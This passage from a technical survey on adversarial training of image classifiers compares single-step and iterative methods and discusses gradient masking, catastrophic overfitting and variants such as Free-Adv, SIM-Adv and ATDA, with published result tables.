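*Plug-And-Pipeline* proposes a defense that fits both classes. It trains on FGSM examples as usual, but also sets aside a tenth of a batch and builds iterative examples from those images over the next several updates. At each update, it makes FGSM examples of matching strength from the same images and penalises differences between the network's raw scores for the two versions. The extra FGSM and iterative steps each add 0.1 to γ, bringing it to 1.2. Vivek B.S. and colleagues regard the result as single-step training with an added penalty, but under the definitions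 of Liu and colleagues, it uses both kinds of adversarial example.

### Two-step PGD

*ZK-GanDef* defines a single-step attack as one that runs gradient ascent once and an iterative attack as one that repeats it. Training on two-step PGD examples is therefore Iter-Adv, while training on one-step PGD examples would be Single-Adv, despite the name PGD. The two-step case shows that the classes are a poor guide to how much computation training takes.

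It makes sense to separate single-step from iterative adversarial training because only an attack that recomputes the gradient can change direction as the loss surface curves.

Two-step PGD-Adv, though, is much closer in computation to FGSM-Adv than to the usual forms of PGD-Adv. It needs three forward-backward passes per update, compared with two for FGSM-Adv and eight for seven-step PGD-Adv. All the ImageNet networks in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues were trained with one, two or three steps, so the Single-Adv and Iter-Adv networks in that group needed similar amounts of computation.

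Liu and colleagues suggest a version of SIM-Adv that takes two steps per epoch, using more computation to improve accuracy. They leave it to future work and do not mention that this small change would put their method in the Iter-Adv class.

### Other names and taxonomies

Wiyatno and colleagues also name defenses after the attack that supplies the training examples, adding "AT" for adversarial training, as in FGSM-AT. They describe PGD-AT as the case where clean images have no weight in the loss, so the name as they use it also indicates what the training batches contain. *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2020) puts the attack last, as in "adv.PGD".

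The same name can also refer to different methods. Zhao and colleagues say that FGSM-AT starts from uniform random noise and cite Goodfellow and colleagues, but the original method starts from the clean image. Results for "FGSM-AT" are therefore hard to interpret without the details of the attack.

"Single-step" and "multi-step" adversarial training are the plainest names for the two classes. Vivek B.S. and colleagues use these names as well as "non-iterative" and "iterative", and they separate the classes in the same way as Liu and colleagues.

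Zhao and colleagues call multi-step training "conventional" and single-step training "fast". PGD-Adv is "conventional" in the sense that it has become standard, although FGSM-Adv is older. "Fast adversarial training" is a common term that also appears in the titles of papers by He and colleagues and by Pan and Yao, but it describes a method's purpose rather than how it works. Two-step PGD-Adv takes fewer than half the passes of seven-step PGD-Adv, but it is not "fast" by Zhao and colleagues' definition because its attack has more than one step.

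The survey's main taxonomy has three parts:

- The data part covers extra or generated images, ordinary augmentation, and the attacks that make adversarial examples.
- The network part covers the architecture and components such as activation functions and normalisation layers.
- The training configuration part covers the loss, the labels, and the way training adjusts the weights.

The survey puts the choice between single-step and multi-step attacks in the data part, but the choice also comes up under training configuration, which covers losses for conventional and fast training separately. The three parts therefore work better as a description of a defense's features than as exclusive classes.

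This makes the scheme less tidy than a division into two classes, but it captures what that division leaves out. The survey's general algorithm has separate entries for the attack's starting perturbation, the number of steps, the attack's loss and the training loss. It also distinguishes the network under attack from the network in training, which accommodates ensemble adversarial training. Changes that carry over between epochs count as a choice of starting perturbation:

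$$\delta_{e+1} = \delta_e + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla L(x+\delta_e)\big)$$

Here δₑ is the change to an image *x* at epoch *e*. This is the update rule of SIM-Adv when combined with α = ε/n1, a limit on the total change and a reset every n2 epochs.

The distinction between single-step and iterative training is standard, but the labels Single-Adv and Iter-Adv seem to be used mainly by Liu, Khalil and Khreishah. Wiyatno et al., Vivek B.S. et al. and Zhao et al. use the suffix "-AT" instead of "-Adv", and most of the relevant research is easier to find by searching for "single-step", "multi-step" or "fast" adversarial training.

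## Why single-step training fails against iterative attacks

Networks trained on single-step examples resist the attack they trained on, but iterative attacks still fool them, as Kurakin and colleagues found on ImageNet and Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues trace this to the training objective. A network can lower its loss on single-step examples either by becoming robust or by making the single-step attack weak.

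### Two ways to lower the training loss

In FGSM-Adv, the attack uses the gradient of the network in training. Every weight update therefore changes both the network's answers and the strength of the next attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that, for a flexible enough network, at least two very different solutions minimise the training loss. In one, no permitted change causes a high loss:

$$L(x_{\text{FGSM}}) \approx \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta) \approx 0$$

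In the other, which they call a degenerate minimum, the loss is low at the FGSM example but high elsewhere in the box:

$$L(x_{\text{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta)$$

Suppose one network has a loss of 0.2 at the clean image, 0.3 halfway along the FGSM step and 0.4 at the end. Another has losses of 0.1, 5 and 0.1 at the same points. FGSM training uses only the loss at the end of the step, so it favours the second network despite the loss of 5 halfway along. PGD takes smaller steps and could stop at the peak, so PGD-Adv would penalise the second network heavily.

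The second network still makes errors, but its gradients no longer lead an attack to them. This is called gradient masking. An attacker can still find the errors by taking more steps, moving away from the image before computing the gradient, or using another network's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

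### Evidence from ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues tested the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on images changed by a single step towards the least likely class. They could not compute the true maximum of the loss, so they approximated it with an iterative attack. The single step reached an average of 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The cosine similarity between the single-step and iterative changes fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network had larger gradients than the ordinary one (an average norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10), so a flat loss does not explain why the single step was weaker. The network's loss was sharply curved close to the images.

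They also trained an Inception ResNet v2 in the same way. The table gives error rates on 10,000 test images with a budget of 16/256. All the attacks aim at the least likely class, and all except the transferred one use the target network's own gradients.

| Network | Training | One step | One step, transferred from Inception v4 | Random move, then one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
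| Inception v3 | Single-step | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Attacks on the ordinary networks worked much better when they used the target's own gradients. But examples made on an unrelated Inception v4 did more damage to the adversarially trained networks than examples made with those networks' own gradients, even though the attacker knew less about the target. This is strong evidence of gradient masking, and it undermines Kurakin and colleagues' hope that their network would resist attackers who cannot see its weights. The masking was milder in the Inception ResNet v2, where a second gradient step still helped the attacker more than a random move.

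Single-step examples made on adversarially trained networks were also weaker against other networks. Examples made on the ordinary Inception v3 caused a 39.2% error rate on Inception v4, compared with 31.1% for examples made on the adversarially trained Inception v3. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself. If it had only taught the network to resist the FGSM pattern, the network's examples should have fooled other networks as often as before.

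### Ensemble adversarial training

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues propose ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the attack gradients from fixed, pre-trained networks. The network being trained cannot weaken those attacks by changing its own weights. The next table gives error rates. Its last column shows the error rate for the worst of 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

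| Network | Training | Clean images | One step, own gradients | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two pre-trained networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three pre-trained networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
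| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two pre-trained networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training slightly reduced clean accuracy and gave much better protection against transferred attacks. Adding a third pre-trained network improved protection very little. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that separating the attack from the network being trained matters more than using varied attacks. Their ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defenses, with 95.3% accuracy on images the organisers had chosen to be easy.

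Ensemble training also reduced gradient masking, making the gradients more informative. On the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, the single-step attack again reached 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss, and two gradient steps again beat a random step followed by one gradient step. But when the attacker could use the network's own gradients, iterative attacks and R+FGSM-style attacks caused about as many errors as after plain single-step training.

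The method therefore suits only a defender who can keep the weights secret. Even then, the theoretical guarantee covers only attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training. Tramèr and colleagues did not test attackers who query the network, but they point out that these attackers could estimate the gradients from the network's confidence scores and then use R+FGSM.

### Catastrophic overfitting

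Tramèr and colleagues examined fully trained networks, while Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, tracked robust accuracy during training. They found that single-step training often works at first and then fails suddenly, which they named catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their FGSM-trained network became moderately robust to PGD, then lost all robustness within a couple of epochs. The final network scored 85.18% on clean images and 0.00% under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Stopping before the collapse preserved 38.86% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy had reached only 71.14% by then.

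Overfitting usually means that a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. After catastrophic overfitting, however, accuracy under PGD is zero even on the training images. The network has overfitted to the single-step attack used in training. In robust overfitting, by contrast, the network still resists PGD on its training images.

Wong and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule, the number of epochs, and the attack's starting point and step size all affect whether the collapse happens. The random seed also matters. When they repeated the R+FGSM training of Tramèr and colleagues on MNIST with ten seeds, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36.1 percentage points, so some runs evidently became robust while others failed almost completely.

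### The collapse at fine resolution

Most researchers test robustness once per epoch, which is too infrequent to show how it collapses. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained an FGSM-Adv network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and saved its weights every 100 batches. Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. The table compares the last checkpoint before the collapse with the next one.

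| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

With checkpoints every 25 batches, the steep part of the fall took 75 batches, or about a fifth of an epoch. The gradient direction began to change earlier. In a finer measurement, the cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before accuracy under PGD-10 fell. Teymourian and colleagues saw the same order in their own FGSM run, where two measures of gradient alignment started to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Because the misalignment came first, it is not just an effect of lost robustness, but this order does not show that it caused the loss.

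The network loses robustness on some images earlier than on others. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that 16% of the initially robust ones failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These images started with a smaller margin between the true class's raw score and the highest score of any other class. In a second run, images lost robustness in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

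Short iterative attacks can miss the collapse completely. Measured accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network. Pan attributes the rise in clean accuracy to the same masking. Once the training attack becomes ineffective, the network is essentially training on clean images.

### Loss of local linearity

The most direct explanation concerns the approximation behind FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how well it holds with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

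$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\ \nabla L(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is a random point in the box of permitted changes. The value is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the box and close to 0 if the gradients are unrelated.

When a ResNet-18 was trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch, around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%, so the single step had been almost as good as a full search. FGSM training works at first because networks start out with well-aligned gradients. Alignment was 0.85 for the untrained ResNet-18, and it has a proven lower bound of 0.5 for very wide one-layer convolutional networks with random weights.

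A collapse must involve some loss of linearity, because if the gradient were constant throughout the box, FGSM would find the worst permitted change, and a network that resisted FGSM would also resist PGD. The drop in alignment is therefore part of the collapse and does not explain what starts it.

To look for a cause, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a single-layer convolutional network with four filters, using a budget of 10/255. It collapsed in the same way, so the problem does not require a deep network. One of the filters had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

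On a clean image, most of the filter's outputs are negative, so the network's ReLUs switch them off. A little noise makes nearly half of them positive, and the gradient then comes from a different set of units. If all units have output weights of equal size, the alignment for a single filter is the number of units active on both the clean and noisy images, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers active on each. With 4 units active on the clean image, 49 on the noisy one and 2 on both, the alignment is 2/√(4 × 49), or about 0.14.

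Removing the filter shows that it caused the non-linearity in this small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify individual filters responsible for it in deep networks. Their best causal evidence there is that penalizing misaligned gradients during training prevented the collapse, even with a budget of 32/255. Misalignment appears to be necessary for the collapse, but this does not explain why the weights move towards misalignment.

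### A fixed step length

Wong and colleagues had earlier suggested that a network might learn to resist only changes of the full budget, because FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by that amount when it starts from the clean image. Several measurements fit this explanation. They found that PGD tends to change pixel values by intermediate amounts when attacking a collapsed network, but by close to the full budget when attacking a healthy one. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the average size of an iterative attack's changes falls together with robust accuracy. The drop in size was visible even with a two-step attack that fooled the network only 16% of the time.

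*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares FGSM perturbations at 20%, 60% and 100% of their full length. After catastrophic overfitting, shorter perturbations did more damage than longer ones. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) described the same pattern, which *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) calls "decision boundary distortion".

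Teymourian and colleagues describe a more detailed version, "epsilon overfitting," in which accuracy under FGSM falls and then recovers as the step gets longer. They also tested steps in the opposite direction, which should make an image easier to classify. Accuracy stayed high at 2/255 but dropped sharply at 6/255. The distortion therefore extends beyond the segment that FGSM crosses in training.

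All these measurements describe networks that have already collapsed, but experiments that change the step length give evidence about what causes collapse. When Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point in the box, a step of 10/255 gave 46.06% robust accuracy, while a step of 16/255 caused collapse and reduced robust accuracy to 0.00%. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divides CIFAR-10 into subsets by the size of the images' gradients and trains a network on each. Longer steps made collapse more likely, and the networks trained on the subsets with the largest gradients collapsed first. In a collapsed network, the loss was highest in the middle of the box.

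However, training on changes of a fixed size is not enough to cause a collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion modified PGD-Adv so that the final change to every pixel value was exactly plus or minus the full budget. Over five seeds, robust accuracy averaged 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-Adv and zero for FGSM-Adv. The network resisted smaller changes without training on them because the iterative search had determined the sign of each pixel's change.

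Varying the step length does not guarantee success either. Kurakin and colleagues drew a new budget for every image, and their ImageNet network still had masked gradients. Step length probably matters mainly because the linear approximation gets worse with distance. For a smooth loss, the approximation error grows with the square of the step length, so doubling the step roughly quadruples it. Teymourian and colleagues also blame a lack of variety in the attack's directions, and the experiment with corners does not rule that out.

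### Attacks that make images easier

After a collapse, the training attack often lowers the loss that it should raise. In *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared the labels that a CIFAR-10 network gave each training image before and after the attack. After their run collapsed in epoch 91, the attack rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and it pushed most misclassified images into their true class. They call this "label flipping". It resembles label leaking and helps explain why clean accuracy survives, because the attacked training images had become harmless or even helpful.

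These counts show only that label flipping accompanies the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues tracked one run batch by batch and found that gradient alignment began to change before the share of images that the attack made easier did. This suggests that such images result from the distorted loss, although they may help keep the network collapsed.

Tong and colleagues also tried attacking only the images that the network already misclassified, leaving the others clean. Accuracy then fluctuated sharply from epoch to epoch. This experiment is weak evidence about the collapse itself, because it also changed the share of clean images in training and used a step of only 4/255.

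### A backdoor-like shortcut

The random-label test of He and colleagues showed that a collapsed network can predict the label from the attack's pattern instead of from the image. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this effect to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a trigger pattern in the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. In catastrophic overfitting, the network instead produces the trigger through its own gradients and learns to respond to it.

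Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing the training. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained on single-step examples with a random start and a budget of 16/255, ended with 0.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD. They then kept a running average of the attack patterns for each class and penalised patterns that resembled their class's average. This prevented the collapse, and accuracy under the same attack was 21.00%. As printed, however, the penalty depends on the network's weights only through a sign function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it is unclear how the penalty influences the weights.

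A second intervention penalised weights that were unusually large for their layer, which Zhao and colleagues suspect carry the shortcut. It prevented the collapse in all three runs, whereas an ordinary penalty on squared weights did not. In the same comparison, the gradient-alignment penalty of Andriushchenko and Flammarion failed in all three runs, although it had worked at this budget in their own experiments. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch. This restored normal adversarial training for a while, but the collapse tended to return.

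These interventions are evidence that some kind of shortcut helps cause the collapse. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) also supports this, since its title describes a cause in the data. The evidence that each class has one shared trigger is weaker. After the collapse, the attack patterns of different classes overlapped almost completely, whereas a stable network's patterns were clearly separated by class. Zhao and colleagues respond that the trigger is only a small part of each pattern.

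### Forgotten cross-class features

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, study features that a network uses to recognise more than one class, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. To measure how much a network relies on these shared features, they record how much each internal feature contributes to the true class's raw score on attacked images, and average these contributions for each class. They then add up the positive cosine similarities between the class averages. A high total means that different classes depend on the same features.

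The score dropped to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting. In a PGD-trained network, it was 25.6 at peak robustness and fell to 9.0 by the end of training, as robust overfitting set in. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting shared features is a mechanism behind both kinds of overfitting.

For the single-step case, they show only a correlation between losing shared features and losing robustness. They did not restore the shared features to see whether robustness returned. They also measured the features on images that a collapsed network misclassifies, so the low score may be another symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. Their theory does not distinguish FGSM from PGD, because it concerns a linear classifier trained against the exact worst case. It shows that a large perturbation budget leads such a classifier to drop shared features.

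### Weight drift

Pan asks how the weights get from a robust state to a collapsed one. In addition to the current weights *w*, training kept a running average *w̄*, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, with 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan evaluated networks along the straight line between the two:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w - \bar w)$$

Pan recomputed the training attack at every point on the line. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout and was no lower at the collapsed end. Robust accuracy lost 69–77% of its value, mostly in the last part of the line. Pan concludes that the training loss does not pull the weights back once they start to drift in this direction.

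The 7.5% figure may make the loss look flatter than it is. Pan's training used label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of each label over all the classes. With ten classes, a perfect classifier has a loss of about 1.5 and random guessing has a loss of 2.3. A 7.5% change would be roughly a sixth of the gap between the two.

The path shows that a collapsed network can lie close to a robust one with no barrier between them, but it doesn't show what moves the weights. Pan's informal theory treats the movement as random drift. But for plain FGSM training, Pan also finds a persistent bias that eventually shifts the average of the weights, which suggests that something pushes them in a particular direction. Resetting the weights to their average reversed the collapse for another single-step method but not for FGSM-Adv. Undoing the drift can therefore reverse a collapse only where the average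 itself stays robust.

### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these accounts describe different parts of the same failure. The degenerate minimum explains why a collapsed network can have a low training loss, and at that minimum the loss surface is no longer close to linear. This distortion would arise if the network learned to infer the label from the perturbation, because that shortcut works at the end of the FGSM step but not halfway along. The shortcut would also explain why FGSM images become easier to classify and why shorter steps cause more errors.

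The evidence conflicts on whether training rewards the collapse or merely fails to prevent it. The jump in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% suggests a reward, while Pan's flat path suggests little or no reward at the moment of collapse. Both could be right if the weights first drift across a flat region and the network then learns to exploit the weakened attack, but nobody has tested this sequence directly.

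Researchers also disagree about where in the network the failure lies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced it to one filter in a tiny network, while Zhao and colleagues attribute it to unusually large weights. Pan found it spread widely through a ResNet-18. Restoring the most-changed fifth of the network's weight arrays raised accuracy under PGD-10 only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The shortcut may still begin in large weights, even if the rest of the network soon adapts to it.

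### Collapse in multi-step training

Training with more than one step can still collapse, but at a larger budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared methods on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, training most networks for 30 epochs. FGSM-Adv worked up to 6/255. With a random starting point, it worked up to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

PGD-Adv with two steps, each half the budget, trained successfully at 8/255 but collapsed at larger budgets within the tested range. Free-Adv, which Liu and colleagues count as Single-Adv, also collapsed at larger budgets than FGSM-Adv did. Ten-step PGD-Adv did not collapse at budgets up to 16/255. Taking two steps halves the distance over which the linear approximation has to hold before the attack computes a new gradient, and taking ten shortens it further.

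These thresholds depend on the data and the training schedule. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the methods performed about equally well only up to 4/255. On ImageNet, FGSM-Adv did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the version with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM-Adv did not, the reverse of the order on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

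## Spreading the attack steps over several updates

Iterative training is slow because it takes all its attack steps before each weight update. Some methods take only one step per update but save the changed image and continue from it later, so the steps add up over several updates. Free-Adv returns to the same images straight away, whereas SIM-Adv and ATTA return to them in the next epoch.

### Free-Adv

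The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also supply the gradient for the pixels at almost no extra cost. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use this to avoid separate attack passes. Free-Adv handles a batch as follows:

1. Add the current change δ to the images and run them forward and backward once, which gives the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
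2. Update the weights.
3. Move every entry of δ by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to ±ε.
4. Replay the same batch until it has gone through these steps *m* times, then go on to the next batch and keep δ.

The replays would make training *m* times as long, so Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by *m*. For example, they replace eighty epochs of ordinary training with ten epochs of eight replays each, which takes the same number of passes and weight updates. The attack is always slightly out of date because step 3 uses a gradient from before the weight update.

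Training on one batch several times in a row could make the network forget other images. Shafahi and colleagues measured this risk by training networks with replays but no attack. Clean accuracy fell as the number of replays, *m*, grew, but even with sixteen replays it was higher than the 87.25% on CIFAR-10 and 59.87% on CIFAR-100 reached by networks trained with seven-step PGD-Adv.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a wide ResNet with a budget of 8/255.

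| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free-Adv, *m* = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free-Adv, *m* = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free-Adv, *m* = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free-Adv, *m* = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-Adv, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With eight replays, Free-Adv matched PGD-Adv in about a seventh of the time, but this saving depends on the training schedule. Wong and colleagues later ran both methods with a learning rate that rises and then falls, which lets networks train in far fewer epochs. This sped up PGD-Adv more, and both methods then needed about 17.5 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy.

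On ImageNet, Free-Adv ran on four graphics processors in under 50 hours. With a budget of 2/255 and four replays, the network scored 43.4% under 100-step PGD. At 4/255, two-step PGD-Adv was more robust than Free-Adv, scoring 36.3% compared with 31.8%, but took about 3.5 times as long. Using Free-Adv on a larger network, a ResNet-152, narrowed the gap to 0.3 points but took 2.4 times as long as on the smaller network, which removed much of the time saving.

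Free-Adv also carries δ over to the next batch, which contains different images. Teymourian and colleagues explain this choice by pointing to universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many images. Wong and colleagues doubted that one batch's δ is a good starting point for the next, and suspected that any non-zero start would do. They tested this with FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 42.37% when starting from the previous batch's δ, 44.01% from a random start, and zero from the clean image, so the carried-over δ evidently held little useful information about the new images.

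### Large steps and unfinished examples

Liu and colleagues asked how much of the iterative search training could do without. They attacked networks with BIM(n,n), which divides the budget into *n* equal steps, and measured

$$\rho = \frac{\text{error rate with } n \text{ steps}}{\text{error rate with 30 steps}}$$

They did this with an ordinary network and a BIM-trained one on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In all six cases, ρ levelled off at about five steps. They concluded that training with about five steps should work as well as training with thirty.

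The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it varied the test attack and not the training attack. Their 2019 workshop paper does compare two training attacks. On MNIST, BIM(10)-Adv and BIM(30)-Adv scored almost the same under BIM(30), 93.2% and 93.5%. On Fashion-MNIST they scored 66.0% and 70.8%, so training with smaller steps still helped there.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues stopped BIM after each step and counted the errors that the intermediate examples caused. They used BIM(10,30) on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and BIM(7,30) on CIFAR-10. Against BIM-trained networks, ρ rose quickly to about 0.8 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10. The rise slowed at step 10 on the first two datasets and step 7 on CIFAR-10, when a pixel value can first reach the perturbation limit.

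These ratios somewhat overstate how effective the unfinished examples are, because the error rate includes images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues trained with BIM(4,7)-Adv had an error rate of 19% on clean images and 53% under BIM(4,20), so its ρ would be 0.36 before the attack took its first step. If its ρ were 0.9, the unfinished examples would still cause about 84% of the errors that the full attack adds, which supports using these examples for training.

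### SIM-Adv

The single-step epoch-iterative method (SIM-Adv) combines the two findings. In each epoch it takes one fairly large step of ε/n1 from the image saved in the previous epoch, trains on the result and saves it. After n2 epochs it returns to the clean image. Under SIM(10,20) on MNIST, a pixel value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the maximum perturbation ε in the tenth epoch and stays there until the reset. The table shows how a pixel value changes when its gradient turns negative in epoch 13, assuming it reaches neither black nor white.

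| Epoch | Sign of the gradient | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | +0.03 |
| 5 | + | +0.15 |
| 10 | + | +0.30 |
| 12 | + | +0.30 |
| 13 | − | +0.27 |
| 16 | − | +0.18 |
| 20 | − | +0.06 |
| 21 (after the reset) | − | −0.03 |

The table shows a weakness of small steps. The network changes after every batch, but each pixel value can move only 0.03 per epoch, so it needs twenty epochs to cross the box. From epoch 13 on, lowering the pixel value in the table would have raised the loss, but it is still above its original value when the cycle ends. The CIFAR-10 version, SIM(2,10), takes steps of 4/255 and can cross the box in four epochs.

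Setting n2 higher than n1 trains the network on strong examples more often. Over twenty epochs, SIM(10,10) would hold a pixel with a steady gradient at the edge of the budget in only two epochs, the tenth and the twentieth, while SIM(10,20) would hold it there for eleven. Liu and colleagues found that extra steps could also matter in PGD-Adv. They kept the number of steps at 30 and varied the step size on Fashion-MNIST. Training with the smallest steps, ε/30, gave significantly lower robust accuracy than training with larger ones. They suspect the random start is the cause, because with steps that small, a pixel value that starts at the wrong edge of the box can get no further than its original value by the end of the attack.

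The workshop paper tested an early version of SIM-Adv with steps of ε/10 and a reset every 20 epochs. BIM(10) and BIM(30) here mean BIM(10,10) and BIM(30,30).

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, BIM(10) | MNIST, BIM(30) | Fashion-MNIST, BIM(30) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-Adv | 99.10% | 98.65% | 2.16% | 2.13% | 6.18% | 17.1 |
| ATDA | 97.80% | 97.90% | 86.6% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 26.2 |
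| Early SIM-Adv | 99.08% | 96.71% | 94.21% | 94.04% | 66.03% | 18.7 |
| BIM(10)-Adv | 98.97% | 96.74% | 93.29% | 93.24% | 65.96% | 56.5 |
| BIM(30)-Adv | 99.06% | 95.71% | 93.39% | 93.51% | 70.75% | 142.4 |

FGSM-Adv and SIM-Adv both compute one attack gradient per update, yet FGSM-Adv almost completely failed under BIM, while SIM-Adv did about as well as BIM(10)-Adv. On MNIST, SIM-Adv led the BIM-trained networks by less than a point, which is too little to mean much. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 4.7 points behind BIM(30)-Adv.

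### The case against ATDA

ATDA was the strongest single-step rival in that comparison. Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, observed that FGSM reaches only the boundary of the box and so gives the network an unrepresentative sample of adversarial examples. They treated this as a problem of domain adaptation, in which a model has to carry what it learned from one kind of data over to another kind with few examples. Their training loss is

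$$L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{CORAL}} + L_{\text{MMD}} + L_{\text{margin}})$$

The first two terms are the ordinary losses on clean and FGSM images. The others are computed from the network's raw scores. CORAL penalises differences between the covariances of the clean and adversarial scores, and MMD penalises differences between their averages. The margin term draws each image's scores towards the centre of its own class and away from the centres of other classes. To avoid label leaking, the attack uses the network's predicted label instead of the true one.

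Song and colleagues reported that ATDA resisted PGD and other attacks it had not been trained on. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why these results looked better than they should have. One is the budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, at which even FGSM-Adv is moderately robust. The other is the learning rate, and the next table shows the effect of lowering it from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ (printed as e⁻³ and e⁻⁴).

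| Dataset | Learning rate | FGSM | BIM(30,30) | Madry(30,30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10⁻³ | 96.37% | 73.97% | 54.75% |
| MNIST | 10⁻⁴ | 98.03% | 19.91% | 1.23% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10⁻³ | 83.59% | 49.41% | 32.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10⁻⁴ | 84.03% | 33.82% | 11.37% |

Liu and colleagues argue that a smaller learning rate should lead training to the same solution or a better one, so the fault must lie in ATDA's loss. The premise is doubtful because the learning rate affects which of many possible solutions training reaches. But ATDA's accuracy under FGSM rose while its accuracy under iterative attacks fell, as in catastrophic overfitting. The same change made SIM-Adv more robust, raising its accuracy under BIM(10,40) on MNIST from 89.93% to 92.55%.

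They also added ATDA's extra terms to BIM-Adv, to separate the terms' effect from that of FGSM. The terms did not improve accuracy under BIM(30,30), and they lowered it under Madry(30,30) once λ reached about 0.15. Song and colleagues had reported a considerable improvement from adding the terms to PGD training. The two experiments used different training attacks, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

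The loss would not prevent a collapse, probably because it compares the network's scores only at the clean image and at the end of the FGSM step. A network can satisfy every term and still have a high loss halfway between those two points.
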